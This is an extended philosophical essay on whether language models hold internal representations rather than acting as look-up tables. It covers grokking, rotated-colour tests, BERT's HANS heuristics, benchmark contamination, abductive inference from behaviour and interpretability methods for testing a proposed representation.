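### From predicting well to modelling the world

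The opposing argument is based on what a model must do to predict text well. Suppose a shop receipt in the training text lists bread at 3.20, cheese at 4.50 and apples at 1.75, followed by the word "Total". To predict what comes next, a model has to produce 9.45. If it can do this for receipts it has never seen, it seems that something in it must keep track of the prices and add them up. Text contains traces of many other processes, including chess games and people's plans, so a model that predicted all text well would apparently need to track them all.

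Beckmann and Queloz give a more careful version of this argument. Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, and in hundreds of languages. A model can better predict what comes next if it treats all of these as references to the same bridge, so training favours developing a single internal state that responds to all of them. By the same reasoning, a model will never learn a distinction that does not improve its predictions. They use this argument to explain why one might expect such states, and cite experiments as evidence that models have them.

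The argument fails as a proof because it relies on a perfect predictor, and no actual model is one. Receipt totals make up a tiny share of the training text, so a model can score very well on average while guessing most of them. Even perfect totals would show only that the outputs match the sums, and a large enough lookup table of receipts would produce the same outputs.

Researchers have also observed networks that switch from retrieving memorised answers to working them out during a single training run. This happens in *grokking*, which was first seen in small networks trained on arithmetic. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, the network at first makes few errors on its training examples but does badly on new ones, because it has memorised the examples. With more training, it can suddenly become accurate on new examples as well. Its internal complexity, which grew during memorisation,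 often falls at the same time, which suggests that a simpler general method has replaced the stored examples. The design, the training examples and the objective stay the same throughout, so they cannot by themselves determine whether a network retrieves its answers or works them out.

### From systematic behaviour to symbols

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn inferred a particular kind of inner structure from systematic behaviour. They thought an account of the mind should explain why anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". If the mind represents the first sentence with a complex symbol made up of separate symbols for Jerry, Paul and loving, it can represent the second by rearranging those parts. If the mind used a table of sentences instead, it would be a coincidence that the table contained both. Fodor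 and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network could explain systematic thought only by implementing a system of symbols.

The assumption that only symbols with separable parts can explain systematic behaviour can lead to opposite conclusions about language models. Someone impressed by how systematically a model behaves may conclude that it contains such symbols, while someone who looks at its design and finds only lists of numbers may conclude that its systematic behaviour must be superficial.

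The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed that there is another way. Suppose a network uses these four lists of numbers:

| | as the one who loves | as the one who is loved |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Paul | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

To encode "Jerry loves Paul", the network adds the list for Jerry as lover to the list for Paul as loved, which gives (2, 0, 0, 2). "Paul loves Jerry" becomes (2, 0, 0, −2). No part of either sum is a symbol for Jerry, but a later layer can still recover who loves whom by multiplying the sum, position by position, by the list for Jerry as lover and adding up the results. This gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4 for "Jerry loves Paul" and 2 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 0 for "Paul loves Jerry". The same procedure handles both sentences, so it is no coincidence that a network that can process one can also process the other.

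In a 1990 paper, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the parts of such a sum are not really there and so cannot cause anything. Whoever is right, the example shows that systematic behaviour does not require separable symbols. Yetman's thesis doesn't require them either, since a state can meet the four conditions without having rearrangeable parts.

### The look-up table as a hypothesis

The sceptical claim is testable if we take it to mean that a model is a look-up table. A system that only retrieves stored answers will fail on any input whose answer it has not stored, just as a printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not contain 13 × 12.

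In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine with a list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length, with the replies his aunt Bertha might give. It finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next line. It would talk just like Bertha, but Block argued that it would not be intelligent, because it would only be repeating what its programmers had written down.

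A language model can't be a machine like Block's, and one can show this by counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}$$

or about 10⁹⁴. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which is less than 2 × 10¹¹. The table would not fit even if each weight could somehow hold a whole entry. Nor does it help that most of these sequences are gibberish. If only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible sequences, more than 500 million for each weight. The model could not have seen most of them in training either. A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion different sequences of 20 tokens, which is one in ten million of the sensible ones.

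This is also an argument from a model's design, and it works because it only tries to rule something out. It rules out little more than a table with an entry for every possible input. GPT-3 has room for a table of what follows each pair of tokens, which would need only 50,000², or 2.5 billion, entries. A model could also store the answers to the most common questions. And it could store far fewer entries if similar inputs shared one.

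Bender and Koller wrote that a system "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to unfamiliar messages. Yetman takes this as a description of language models as look-up tables. It fits at least as well with the view that models will fail on unfamiliar messages, since no finite system could hold an infinite table. On either interpretation, the way to test the claim is to give a model inputs it cannot have stored.

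### What models memorise

Neural networks can memorise a great deal. Yetman cites work by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who found that deep networks of a kind used for images often have enough capacity to memorise a very large set of random data. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so these networks must have stored them. For language models, Yetman cites findings that memorisation is more common in larger models and for text that appears often in the training data. Other findings suggest that later layers do most of the memorising, while earlier layers matter more for generalising.

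Millière and Buckner likewise accept that language models reproduce some training passages word for word. They add that the models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that researchers have found limits to how much a model can memorise.

Some model failures look just like those of a table. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model may be able to name a celebrity's parent but not name the celebrity when given the parent, a failure researchers call the *reversal curse*. A table would fail this way if it stored the fact under the celebrity's name and had no entry for the parent. But when the same facts appear in the prompt, models reverse them without difficulty. The same model can therefore behave like a table when it uses facts learned in training, but not when it uses facts in the prompt. This fits Yetman's claim that models sometimes retrieve and sometimes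 do something else.

### Colours in a rotated space

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, designed an early test in which memorised answers would not help. They used 367 colours, each with a name and an RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0). The three numbers can serve as coordinates in a three-dimensional space where similar colours are close together.

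Patel and Pavlick put 63 examples in each prompt. Six were primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 came from a single region of the colour space, such as the shades of red. The prompt ended with the code of a colour from elsewhere in the space, such as navy blue, and GPT-3 had to name it.

Tables of colour names and codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. To check, Patel and Pavlick repeated the test after rotating the whole colour space, which gave every name a different code but kept the distances between colours the same. A memorised table would now give wrong answers, whereas a model that used the relations between colours should do about as well as before. In a further test they paired names and codes at random, which also destroyed those relations.

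They counted an answer as correct on the *top-3* measure if any of the model's three most probable answers was correct, and on the *top-1* measure if the most probable one was. For colours outside the region shown in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy was:

| Pairing of names and codes | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 34% |
| Rotated | 21% | 36% |
| Random | 11% | 13% |

The rotation made almost no difference, so GPT-3 cannot have relied on remembered pairs of names and codes. The ability was also new at GPT-3's scale. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion weights, had a top-3 accuracy of 19% in the original space and 16% with random pairings.

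The main results counted part of the right name as correct, so for "deep tuscan red", "red" was correct but "wine" was not. Yetman wrongly assumes that the scoring demanded an exact match when suggesting that 34% may be too low an estimate. Patel and Pavlick say that requiring exact matches lowered the scores but did not change the pattern.

They also tested compass directions, which Yetman leaves aside for brevity, and found a sharper contrast. They gave GPT-3 small grids in which the position of a 1 among 0s illustrated north, east and northeast, then asked it to name directions not illustrated in the prompt, such as south and west. Its top-3 accuracy was 60% with the original directions, 61% with rotated ones and 9% with random ones.

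As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the rotated-colour test with newer models. In a related study, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found that the relations between colour terms inside text-only models partly match the relations between colours in human perception. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for such a match in six newer models with two to nine billion weights. The models scored between 0 and 0.2 on a measure where 1 would be a perfect match, and the best scores came before the late layers. Yet simple classifiers using the layers with the best match could sort colours with 96.7% accuracy. A model can apparently distinguish colours without arranging them as human vision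 does, so if GPT-3 used an internal colour space in the rotated-colour test, that space need not have resembled ours.

Newer models have also done badly on a different rotation task. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), GPT-4o passed 1.9% of the English items in a spatial rotation sub-task, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none. These results don't count against Patel and Pavlick's finding, because the task is too different, but they are a reason not to assume that success with one kind of rotation carries over to others.

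### Approximate retrieval

A defender of look-up tables can respond by making the table less exact. Yetman discusses two versions of this idea, both from computer scientists. Walid Saba compares language models to *fuzzy hash tables*, which group inputs with shared features into "buckets" and give similar outputs for inputs in the same one. Subbarao Kambhampati describes what models do as *approximate retrieval*. Such a system can respond to a new input by treating it like a similar one it has already encountered.

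Yetman illustrates this with a toy English-to-French translator that sorts words into buckets by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has stored "cat" (*ca, at*) with *chat*, and "kitten" (*ki, it, tt, te, en*) with *chaton*. When it is given "kitty" (*ki, it, tt, ty*) for the first time, it finds three matching pairs in the bucket for "kitten" and none in the bucket for "cat", so it outputs *chaton*, a good translation.

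Yetman replies that approximate retrieval is not an alternative to representation. To put "kitty" in a bucket, the system has to register which letter pairs the word contains and compare them with stored ones. The buckets are plausibly learned representations of features of the input. If a language model grouped sentences by their grammatical patterns in the same way, approximate retrieval would be one way of using representations.

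This reply risks counting too many things as representations, because one could say much the same about an exact table. To retrieve *chat*, an exact table has to register that the input is "cat", and the state that registers this carries information about the input and causes the output. In Yetman's account, only the requirement of robust behaviour excludes this state, since an exact entry for "cat" is no help with any other word. A bucket that also catches "kitty" is a little more robust, and one that caught every word for a young cat would be much more robust, so the difference between retrieval and representation becomes a matter of degree.

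Yetman can accept this, because a state that registers letter pairs detects features of spelling, and feature detectors are among Yetman's standard examples of sub-personal representations. But Saba and Kambhampati could accept it too, without giving up much. Someone who says that a model only retrieves approximately denies that it has anything that stands in for cats, but is unlikely to deny that it registers spelling.

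So we need to ask which feature the buckets track. For the toy translator, we can find out by testing the word "kite". All three of its letter pairs (*ki, it, te*) are in the bucket for "kitten", so the system translates it as *chaton* too. Given "young cat", it finds *ca* and *at* and answers *chat*. Both mistakes come from matching spelling rather than meaning. A system that represented young cats would give *chaton* for "young cat" and something else for "kite".

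Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptical view, on which models *interpolate* between memorised examples. They succeed on inputs that are similar enough to their training data and fail to generalise reliably beyond it. The evidence is that small changes in a task's wording or structure can make a model's performance collapse. But "similar enough" needs defining, just as the buckets did. A rotated colour code resembles nothing in a table of ordinary codes, but a list of examples followed by a request for the next one resembles a lot of ordinary text. Until the sceptic says which kind of similarity matters, interpolation could explain almost any success or failure.

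### Lossy compression

In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding fine detail, and a program fills in the gaps when it displays the picture. On Chiang's view, a language model similarly does not store the exact words of its sources, so it seldom repeats them exactly and instead fills the gaps with paraphrases, which we mistake for understanding.

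If a model gives a token the probability $p$, an ideal code can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. Without a model, each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 15.6 bits if all were treated as equally likely. Training a model to give higher probabilities to the actual next tokens is therefore the same as training it to make the text shorter to store.

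Yetman agrees that language models compress text but denies that this is evidence against their having representations. Many theories of cognition hold that animals reduce a large amount of input to a few useful internal states and use them to anticipate what comes next. On this view, a model can acquire representations by compressing text.

Compression can produce representations, but this depends on how the system compresses. A ZIP file replaces repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. This makes a long novel shorter, but nothing in the file represents the plot. In other cases, the best way to save space is to find a rule. A table of all the products from 1 × 1 to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million entries, whereas instructions for long multiplication fit on a page, and anyone who follows them has to keep track of digits and carried numbers. The falling complexity in grokking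 suggests that some networks do find such rules. We need evidence about the trained model to know whether a language model has compressed its text by finding rules or more as ZIP does.

Kelly also points out that compression preserves patterns that recur across the training text but loses the connection between a particular statement and its evidence. A model may therefore produce a well-formed reference to a source that doesn't exist. This bears on whether we should trust what models write, but it doesn't show that they lack representations, since a model could represent the format of a citation perfectly and still invent the book.

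### What remains after the table

Yetman argues that if look-up tables cannot explain how a model handles new cases, representations are the best remaining explanation, because there are "no other serious contenders in the offing". Besides the colour study, Yetman relies on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

An argument by elimination is weak if it leaves out a plausible option, and this one leaves out heuristics. Suppose that before seeing the colour results we think there is a 50% chance that GPT-3 uses a table, a 30% chance that it uses a heuristic and a 20% chance that it uses an internal colour space. If the results rule out the table and are equally likely under the other two hypotheses, the probabilities of the heuristic and the colour space both double, to 60% and 40%, so the heuristic remains more likely.

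In the colour study there is an obvious shortcut, which is to answer with the name of the nearest example in the prompt. The usual code for navy blue is (0, 0, 128). Its distance from pure blue, (0, 0, 255), is 127. Its distance from pure red is

$$\sqrt{255^2 + 128^2} \approx 285$$

The reddish examples lie within 150 of pure red, so none can be closer to navy than 285 − 150 = 135. Blue was always in the prompt as a primary colour, which makes it the nearest example. The rule therefore gives "blue", which counted as correct for "navy blue" in the main scoring. The rule works just as well after a rotation, because rotations preserve distances, and it fails when names and codes are paired at random. Patel and Pavlick concede that a coarse notion of numerical closeness, which a model could learn from text, may be enough to tell their colours apart.

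This rule cannot explain all of Patel and Pavlick's results. It never produces a name that is missing from the prompt, so it would get no exact matches for new colours, yet they report the same pattern with exact matching. It also fails with the directions, since "south" was not among the examples. Another shortcut might work there, even after a rotation. A model that had stored "north–south" and "east–west" as pairs of opposites could find the example whose 1 was on the other side of the grid and give the opposite direction. One could reply that a model with the right opposites and a way of applying them to a grid already has a simple representation of directions. To find out whether GPT-3 used anything like this, researchers would need cases in which the shortcut and the representation lead to different answers, or a way to examine the activations that produced its answers.

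## Why can behaviour suggest a representation but not prove one?

Yetman's thesis can look inconsistent. Yetman posits representations to explain robust, systematic and flexible behaviour, and one of the four conditions for being a representation requires robust behaviour. But Yetman also denies that any behaviour is *diagnostic* of a representation, meaning that behaviour alone cannot establish that a system has one.

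As with Shea's squirrel, robust success is a reason to look for a representation, but something else might explain it. The behaviour condition requires that the system's use of the information *enables* the behaviour. We can't establish this causal claim from the behaviour alone, so robust behaviour isn't sufficient for a representation.

### Maha's drive

Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who is heading home from work along a memorised route when her partner rings and asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is now, so she could not get there if she could only repeat routes she had taken before. She arrives home with the children, which suggests that she has a map of the neighbourhood, either on her phone or in her head.

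But Maha could have tried one route after another until she reached the school. Or the streets might happen to be laid out so that a driver who takes every right turn reaches the school from any starting point. Neither method requires a representation of the neighbourhood.

Yetman argues that Maha need not represent even the rule "take every right turn", because people can conform to a rule without representing it. Someone who jiggles a leg when anxious conforms to the rule "jiggle your leg when anxious", but isn't trying to follow it. Maha may turn right when she is lost only because she finds right turns more comfortable.

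Failure is no more conclusive than success. Maha might have a perfect map and still not reach the school because construction has closed every road to it, or because she is distracted. Her map might also have one small mistake in a crucial place.

The example is convincing partly because we know so little about the trip. Suppose Maha had to pass six junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of exits led to the school. A driver who tried the 3⁶ = 729 possible routes in random order would need 365 attempts on average. If Maha arrived after ten minutes, we could rule out random search. We could test the right-turn rule by closing one of the right turns and seeing whether she still got there.

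More behavioural evidence can therefore rule out particular alternative explanations to the map, but not all of them, because a long enough list of stored responses, like the one in Block's imaginary machine, could match any finite record of behaviour. The argument that such a list would not fit into a language model is based on how the model is built, not on how it behaves.

### Performance and competence

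Yetman treats Maha's case as an example of the distinction between what a system does (its performance) and the internal capacity that explains it (its competence). The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous in 1965, and the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between humans and machines in 2020.

Linguists wanted the distinction because people have trouble with some sentences that their grammar allows. Most English speakers stumble over "The letter the lawyer the firm hired wrote arrived", though they easily understand "The letter the lawyer wrote arrived", which is built the same way. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the firm hired the lawyer and the lawyer wrote the letter. Chomskyan linguists would attribute the difficulty to limited memory, not to a gap in the speakers' grammar.

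Sceptics about language models usually use the distinction between competence and performance to discount a model's successes. They argue that a person may pass a test by exercising some ability, while a model passes it by relying on patterns of words that happen to go with the right answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that the distinction also applies to mistakes. If a person's mistake need not show a lack of competence, neither need a model's.

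Millière and Buckner also warn that anyone who blames a failure on some outside limit needs independent evidence of that limit. Otherwise the same excuse would protect a theory from any failure. In the case of the lawyer's letter, the pencil provides this evidence because it eases the burden on memory, which should help if memory is the problem. Similarly, a researcher could check whether a language model succeeds when allowed to write out intermediate steps. Millière and Buckner add that researchers rarely provide such evidence even for humans, and that many cognitive scientists doubt that performance and competence are as separate as Chomsky thought.

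### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers usually evaluate language models with *benchmarks*, standardised tests that let them compare models with people or with one another. A benchmark score measures performance, so interpreting it raises all the problems in Maha's case, as well as some new ones.

One of these is *contamination*, which happens when test questions and their answers get into the training data. Suppose 60 of a test's 100 questions were in a model's training data, and the model has memorised the answers. If it also gets 30 of the 40 new questions right, it will score 90%, although it answered only 75% of the new questions correctly. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that this happened to OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 with problems from the programming contest Codeforces. On problems that had not been in its training data, GPT-4 did much worse than its reported performance.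 Contamination is hard to detect because the usual checks look for matching strings of text and miss paraphrased questions.

Contamination weakens the evidence that a model has a competence, but it doesn't show that the competence is missing. A student who saw the exam paper in advance may know the subject well, but we can't tell from her mark.

Competition between developers causes a similar problem. When a benchmark becomes a target, developers make whatever changes raise the score, even if these do not improve the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Millière and Buckner note that models have quickly overtaken human scores on tests of "natural language understanding" while still making obvious mistakes elsewhere.

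Even with entirely new questions, a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. In a typical *false-belief task*, Leila puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Omar moves them to a shelf. To say where Leila will look first, a child has to consider what she believes, not just where the keys are. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well on such tasks as nine-year-old children. When Tomer Ullman made minor changes to the tasks, the model's performance dropped sharply, even though the tasks still required reasoning about a false belief.

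GPT-3's training text almost certainly included false-belief tasks, so contamination may explain this result. But Millière and Buckner urge caution even if a model passes the altered versions. Psychologists treat the task as a test of reasoning about other minds partly because they have other evidence about people. For example, this ability appears early in childhood and can vary independently of general intelligence. Without comparable evidence about a model, we can't assume that the same answers come from the same ability.

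### BERT and the overlapping words

A 2019 study shows how researchers can detect a shortcut behind a good score. It used *natural language inference*, a task in which a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis. BERT, an early Google model, was right on 84% of the pairs in MNLI, a standard dataset for this task.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues (2019) suspected that models could get many of these answers right without working out what the sentences meant. They built a test set, HANS, around three heuristics. A model using the *lexical overlap* heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists".

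The other two heuristics are special cases of this one. A model using the *subsequence* heuristic accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so it would infer "The actors slept" from "The friend of the actors slept". One using the *constituent* heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, so it would infer "The train is late" from "If the train is late, Sam will walk".

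HANS includes pairs for which each heuristic gives the right answer and pairs for which it gives the wrong one. BERT's accuracy was:

| Heuristic | Where the heuristic is right | Where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give about 50% in both columns. BERT scored far below that where the heuristics were wrong, because it nearly always answered that the premise entailed the hypothesis. *SesameBERT* (2019) explains that pairs contradicting the lexical overlap heuristic are probably too rare in the MNLI training data to stop a model from learning it.

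McCoy and colleagues then trained BERT on MNLI together with examples of all 30 types of sentence pair in HANS. Its accuracy on HANS rose to 100%, but other tests suggest that it had learned something narrower than how to recognise entailment. On two groups of items from an earlier set of sentence pairs by Dasgupta and colleagues, BERT had scored 28% and 26%. After the extra training, it scored 73% on one group but only 33% on the other.

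The researchers also left some types of sentence pair out of the extra training. BERT then scored 8% on pairs like the one about the doctors and the presidents. It scored 0% on valid inferences such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", which the old heuristic gets right. So the extra training failed to teach BERT some cases and also introduced a new kind of mistake.

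This result is old and concerns a model that is small by today's standards. A current model might have no trouble with the same sentences, but the method is still useful. McCoy and colleagues found the heuristics from behaviour alone, by constructing cases where a model that relied on them would answer differently from one that recognised entailment. BERT's overall score of 84% on MNLI could not have distinguished the two.

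A more recent study kept the question the same and changed the conversation around it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models for their views and then gave them a related choice. They might ask a model whether governments should ban single-use plastics, for example, and then have it choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Next, the model debated the issue, faced attempts to persuade it, or read about the subject independently. When the researchers asked again, the models' stated views had changed significantly, and their choices had shifted accordingly.

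The models may have had a stable internal state behind their first answers even though those answers later changed. People also change their minds after a debate or some reading, and a model that never did so would be failing to use relevant information. Robust behaviour only needs to survive changes that make no difference to the right answer. The lexical overlap test is easier to interpret because logic determines which sentences entail which, whereas no comparable standard determines how far a debate about plastics should change someone's view.

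### When is a heuristic a representation?

Suppose BERT had an internal state that tracked how many of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, and that this state helped produce its answers. Yetman asks whether BERT would then represent that a premise entails every hypothesis made from its words.

Yetman answers that this depends on what we count as robust performance. In many ordinary datasets, when a premise entails a hypothesis, the two usually share words. The heuristic therefore works for a wide range of sentences, and a state that drives it could meet the behaviour condition. The heuristic fails on HANS, so the same state does not enable robust performance on that dataset. Similarly, Maha's right turns work from many starting points in her own town but would be useless in another city.

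Yetman thinks that how wide the range of conditions must be depends on what we are trying to explain, so there is no universal cut-off. Suppose we want to know how Saul is so good at making friends. There would be no point in testing him on jellyfish, or while he is asleep, because we want to know how he befriends people in ordinary circumstances. Similarly, BERT's failures on HANS matter little if we want to know why it does well on the usual datasets, but they matter a great deal if we want to know whether it understands language in general.

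The answer also depends on which feature we take the state to represent. On the lexical overlap items in HANS, BERT answered "entails" 95% of the time when this was right and 84% of the time when it was wrong. Its response to overlapping words hardly changed, so its behaviour was robust with respect to *overlap*, even on HANS. It was robust with respect to *entailment* only where overlap and entailment occurred together. A state that caused these answers would be a good candidate for a representation of overlap but a poor one for entailment.

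BERT need not represent the rule that connects the two, either. Its later layers might answer "entails" when the overlap state has a high value, just as Maha might turn right out of habit. We could then say that BERT represents a feature of its input and processes it in a way that conforms to a bad rule.

A researcher who chose the range of conditions after seeing the results could leave out every condition in which the model failed, and then almost any heuristic could pass as a representation of whatever the researcher hoped to find. Researchers can prevent this by deciding on their question first, as we do with Saul, and using it to choose the conditions before running the test.

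### Aizawa's defence of inference from behaviour

Some psychologists have thought that behaviour gives us no reason to posit inner states. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), B. F. Skinner objected that it is suspiciously easy to find that a speaker's ideas have exactly the properties needed to explain what the speaker says. He argued that we invent the ideas to fit the behaviour, so they don't explain it.

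The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replies in *The Evidence for Representations* that scientists in other fields often accept a hypothesis about something they can't observe because of what it would explain. This reasoning is called *abduction*. Aizawa's main example comes from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on how nerve fibres carry signals.

A nerve fibre at rest has a voltage across its membrane. Julius Bernstein's theory was that the membrane briefly lets all ions (electrically charged atoms) through during a signal, so the voltage should fall almost to zero. Aizawa (2025) recounts in *The Scientific Interpretation of Experimental Results* that Hodgkin measured the voltage in 1939 and found that it went past zero. Bernstein's theory couldn't explain this, so Hodgkin had a reason to doubt it. He later suspected that sodium ions rushing into the fibre caused the overshoot. In 1947 he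 reduced the sodium in the surrounding fluid, and the overshoot shrank.

Hodgkin and Huxley took this further in experiments published in 1952. *Scientific Constitutive Abduction* describes how the usual early inward current disappeared when they placed a nerve fibre in a sodium-free fluid, and returned when they restored the sodium. When they changed the voltage to counteract the force driving sodium inwards, the current weakened and eventually reversed, as expected if sodium ions carried it. They could not track the ions themselves, so they inferred the ions' movement from what it would explain.

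Aizawa thinks psychologists can reason about representations in the same way. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed cognitive maps to explain how rats found their way through mazes. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the hippocampus of the rat's brain and took some of them to represent the animal's position and orientation. Tolman had evidence for a map more than twenty years before anyone recorded these cells. Sprevak and Fallon present Aizawa's argument as an answer to researchers who look for evidence of representation only in how neural activity varies with features of the world.

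Aizawa (2026) says in *A Material Theory of Abduction* that scientists presuppose that explaining the evidence gives "some reason" to believe a hypothesis, even if they haven't ruled out every rival. Yetman can agree, since Yetman reasons the same way when using GPT-3's success with rotated colours as evidence against the look-up table. Both can say that Maha's arrival is evidence for a map, but not proof of one.

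However, such evidence does not always favour one explanation over another. If the right-turn rule is as reliable as the map, Maha's arrival supports both equally, just as the colour results could support a heuristic as much as an internal colour space.

To choose between such rival explanations, we need results that only one of them explains. Tolman distinguished narrow "strip maps", which cover little more than a particular route, from broad ones. *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans* reports that he thought the difference would show only when something later changed for the rat. Until then, rats with either kind of map would run the maze equally well.

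The comparison with Hodgkin is also limited because he changed the amount of sodium, the subject of his hypothesis. Someone who tests a language model only with prompts changes its input and has to guess how this affects any representation inside. Relying on prompts makes sense when nothing better is available, as Tolman had to rely on mazes, but researchers with access to a language model's activations can examine and change them directly.

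Aizawa could answer that researchers who look inside a system still have to infer what it represents. When a cell fires more while an animal is in one part of its cage, a neuroscientist has to infer that the cell represents that place. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, likewise argues that even with experiments in neuroscience, we still have to judge representations by the theories that posit them. This is right, but internal evidence is still useful because it gives researchers more results to explain, and a heuristic that fits the behaviour may not fit those results.

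Aizawa accepts that there may be limits to what we can infer from behaviour, and says that philosophers have barely begun to identify them. *Scientific Constitutive Abduction* leaves open whether arguments of this kind confirm hypotheses or only describe how scientists try to confirm them.

### Friedman and Duede's case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that researchers who look inside language models often have their priorities wrong. They criticise attempts to show that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions by finding an internal state that meets a list of conditions for having one. They argue that such methods are too fragile. For example, some classifiers seemed to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true, but they stopped working properly when researchers added negations to the statements. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later studies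 have overcome many such problems.

They are more worried that these methods can't tell similar states of mind apart. A defence lawyer may *accept* in court that her client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. To find out whether she believes it, we would look at what she says and does elsewhere, and at whether her view changes with the evidence or only with what is at stake. An internal state that influenced a model's answers and fitted with its other states might be a belief or an acceptance. Friedman and Duede think we can tell which only by watching how the model behaves across many contexts.

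They borrow an example from a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues about fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had applied electrical signals to the whole body of these fish to study how they avoid jamming one another's signals. When researchers observed the fish catching prey, they realised that whole-body signals were mostly related to communication, while prey produced signals that affected only a small area. They then applied these local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

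Friedman and Duede therefore recommend varying the conditions in which a model works. Researchers can change its training, its standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. Behaviour alone can sometimes answer a practical question. For example, Sui and colleagues found that passages in which models make things up tend to read more like stories than other passages do. A user could check story-like passages more carefully without knowing what mechanism produced them.

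The argument about belief and acceptance does little to weaken Yetman's thesis, which concerns only sub-personal states, such as one that tracks whether a grammatical subject is plural. The electric fish research also fits Yetman's method fairly well. Scientists learned which signals to apply by observing how the fish caught prey, but they still had to apply the signals and study the response to find the mechanism. Friedman and Duede don't deny this. They accept that internal methods may yield important results, but object to relying on them for all or even most of the explanation.

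Friedman and Duede add a demanding standard for behavioural evidence, the *severe test*, which they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed had it been false. Maha's arrival at the school was not a severe test of whether she had a map, because the right-turn rule would also have got her there. A much more severe test would be to close some of the right turns, ask her to go to the library instead and give her fifteen minutes to get there.

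Friedman and Duede accept that even a severe test supports a conclusion only about the context in which researchers run it. The severity of a behavioural test is also limited by which rival explanations the tester has thought of. McCoy and colleagues could write sentences that exposed the overlap heuristic because they already suspected it, but a model using a heuristic that nobody had thought of might pass every test they wrote. Access to the inside of the system makes a different test possible. If someone secretly redraws Maha's map so that the school appears on another street, she should drive to that street if she is relying on the map, but she will take the same route as before if she only ever turns right.

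## How is a proposed representation tested inside a model?

Researchers can do to a language model roughly what the prankster does to Maha's map. They can read the model's activations while it processes a sentence and overwrite them before the next layer uses them. This work belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can follow. Testing for a representation requires both methods that only observe a network and methods that intervene on it, a distinction Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) draw in *Unboxing the Black Box*.

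### The steps

Imagine a model that reliably writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher suspects that it contains a state representing whether the subject is plural. Yetman's conservative methodology, filled in with Harding's safeguards, comes to six steps:

1. **Fix one behaviour and its range.** She chooses the model's choice between "is" and "are" in ordinary English sentences where a phrase such as "to the cabinet" separates the subject from the verb. This settles in advance what "robust" will mean in the behaviour condition.
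2. **State the proposed content and a rival explanation.** She proposes that the state stands for the number of the subject. The rival explanation is that the model matches its verb to the nearest noun. She includes sentences such as "The key to the cabinets", where the two explanations predict different verbs.
3. **Probe for the information.** She trains a small classifier to read the subject's number off the model's activations. This tests the information condition and gives some evidence about exploitability.
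4. **Intervene.** She alters the state so that it reads "singular" where it had read "plural". If the output changes, the state is among its causes, as the role condition requires.
5. **Check what changed.** "Are" should give way to "is", and features that have nothing to do with number should stay as they were. This tests the behaviour condition, because it shows whether the model uses the state as information about number.
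6. **Claim no more than this shows.** Success would support a claim about this state, in this model, for verbs in sentences of this kind. It would not show that the model uses the same state to choose pronouns, or that it has the concept of a plural.

The fifth step matters because almost any damage to a network will change its output. Yetman gives the example of a state that carries information about parts of speech. If removing it only made the model worse at telling dogs from horses, the state would not be representing parts of speech in that context.

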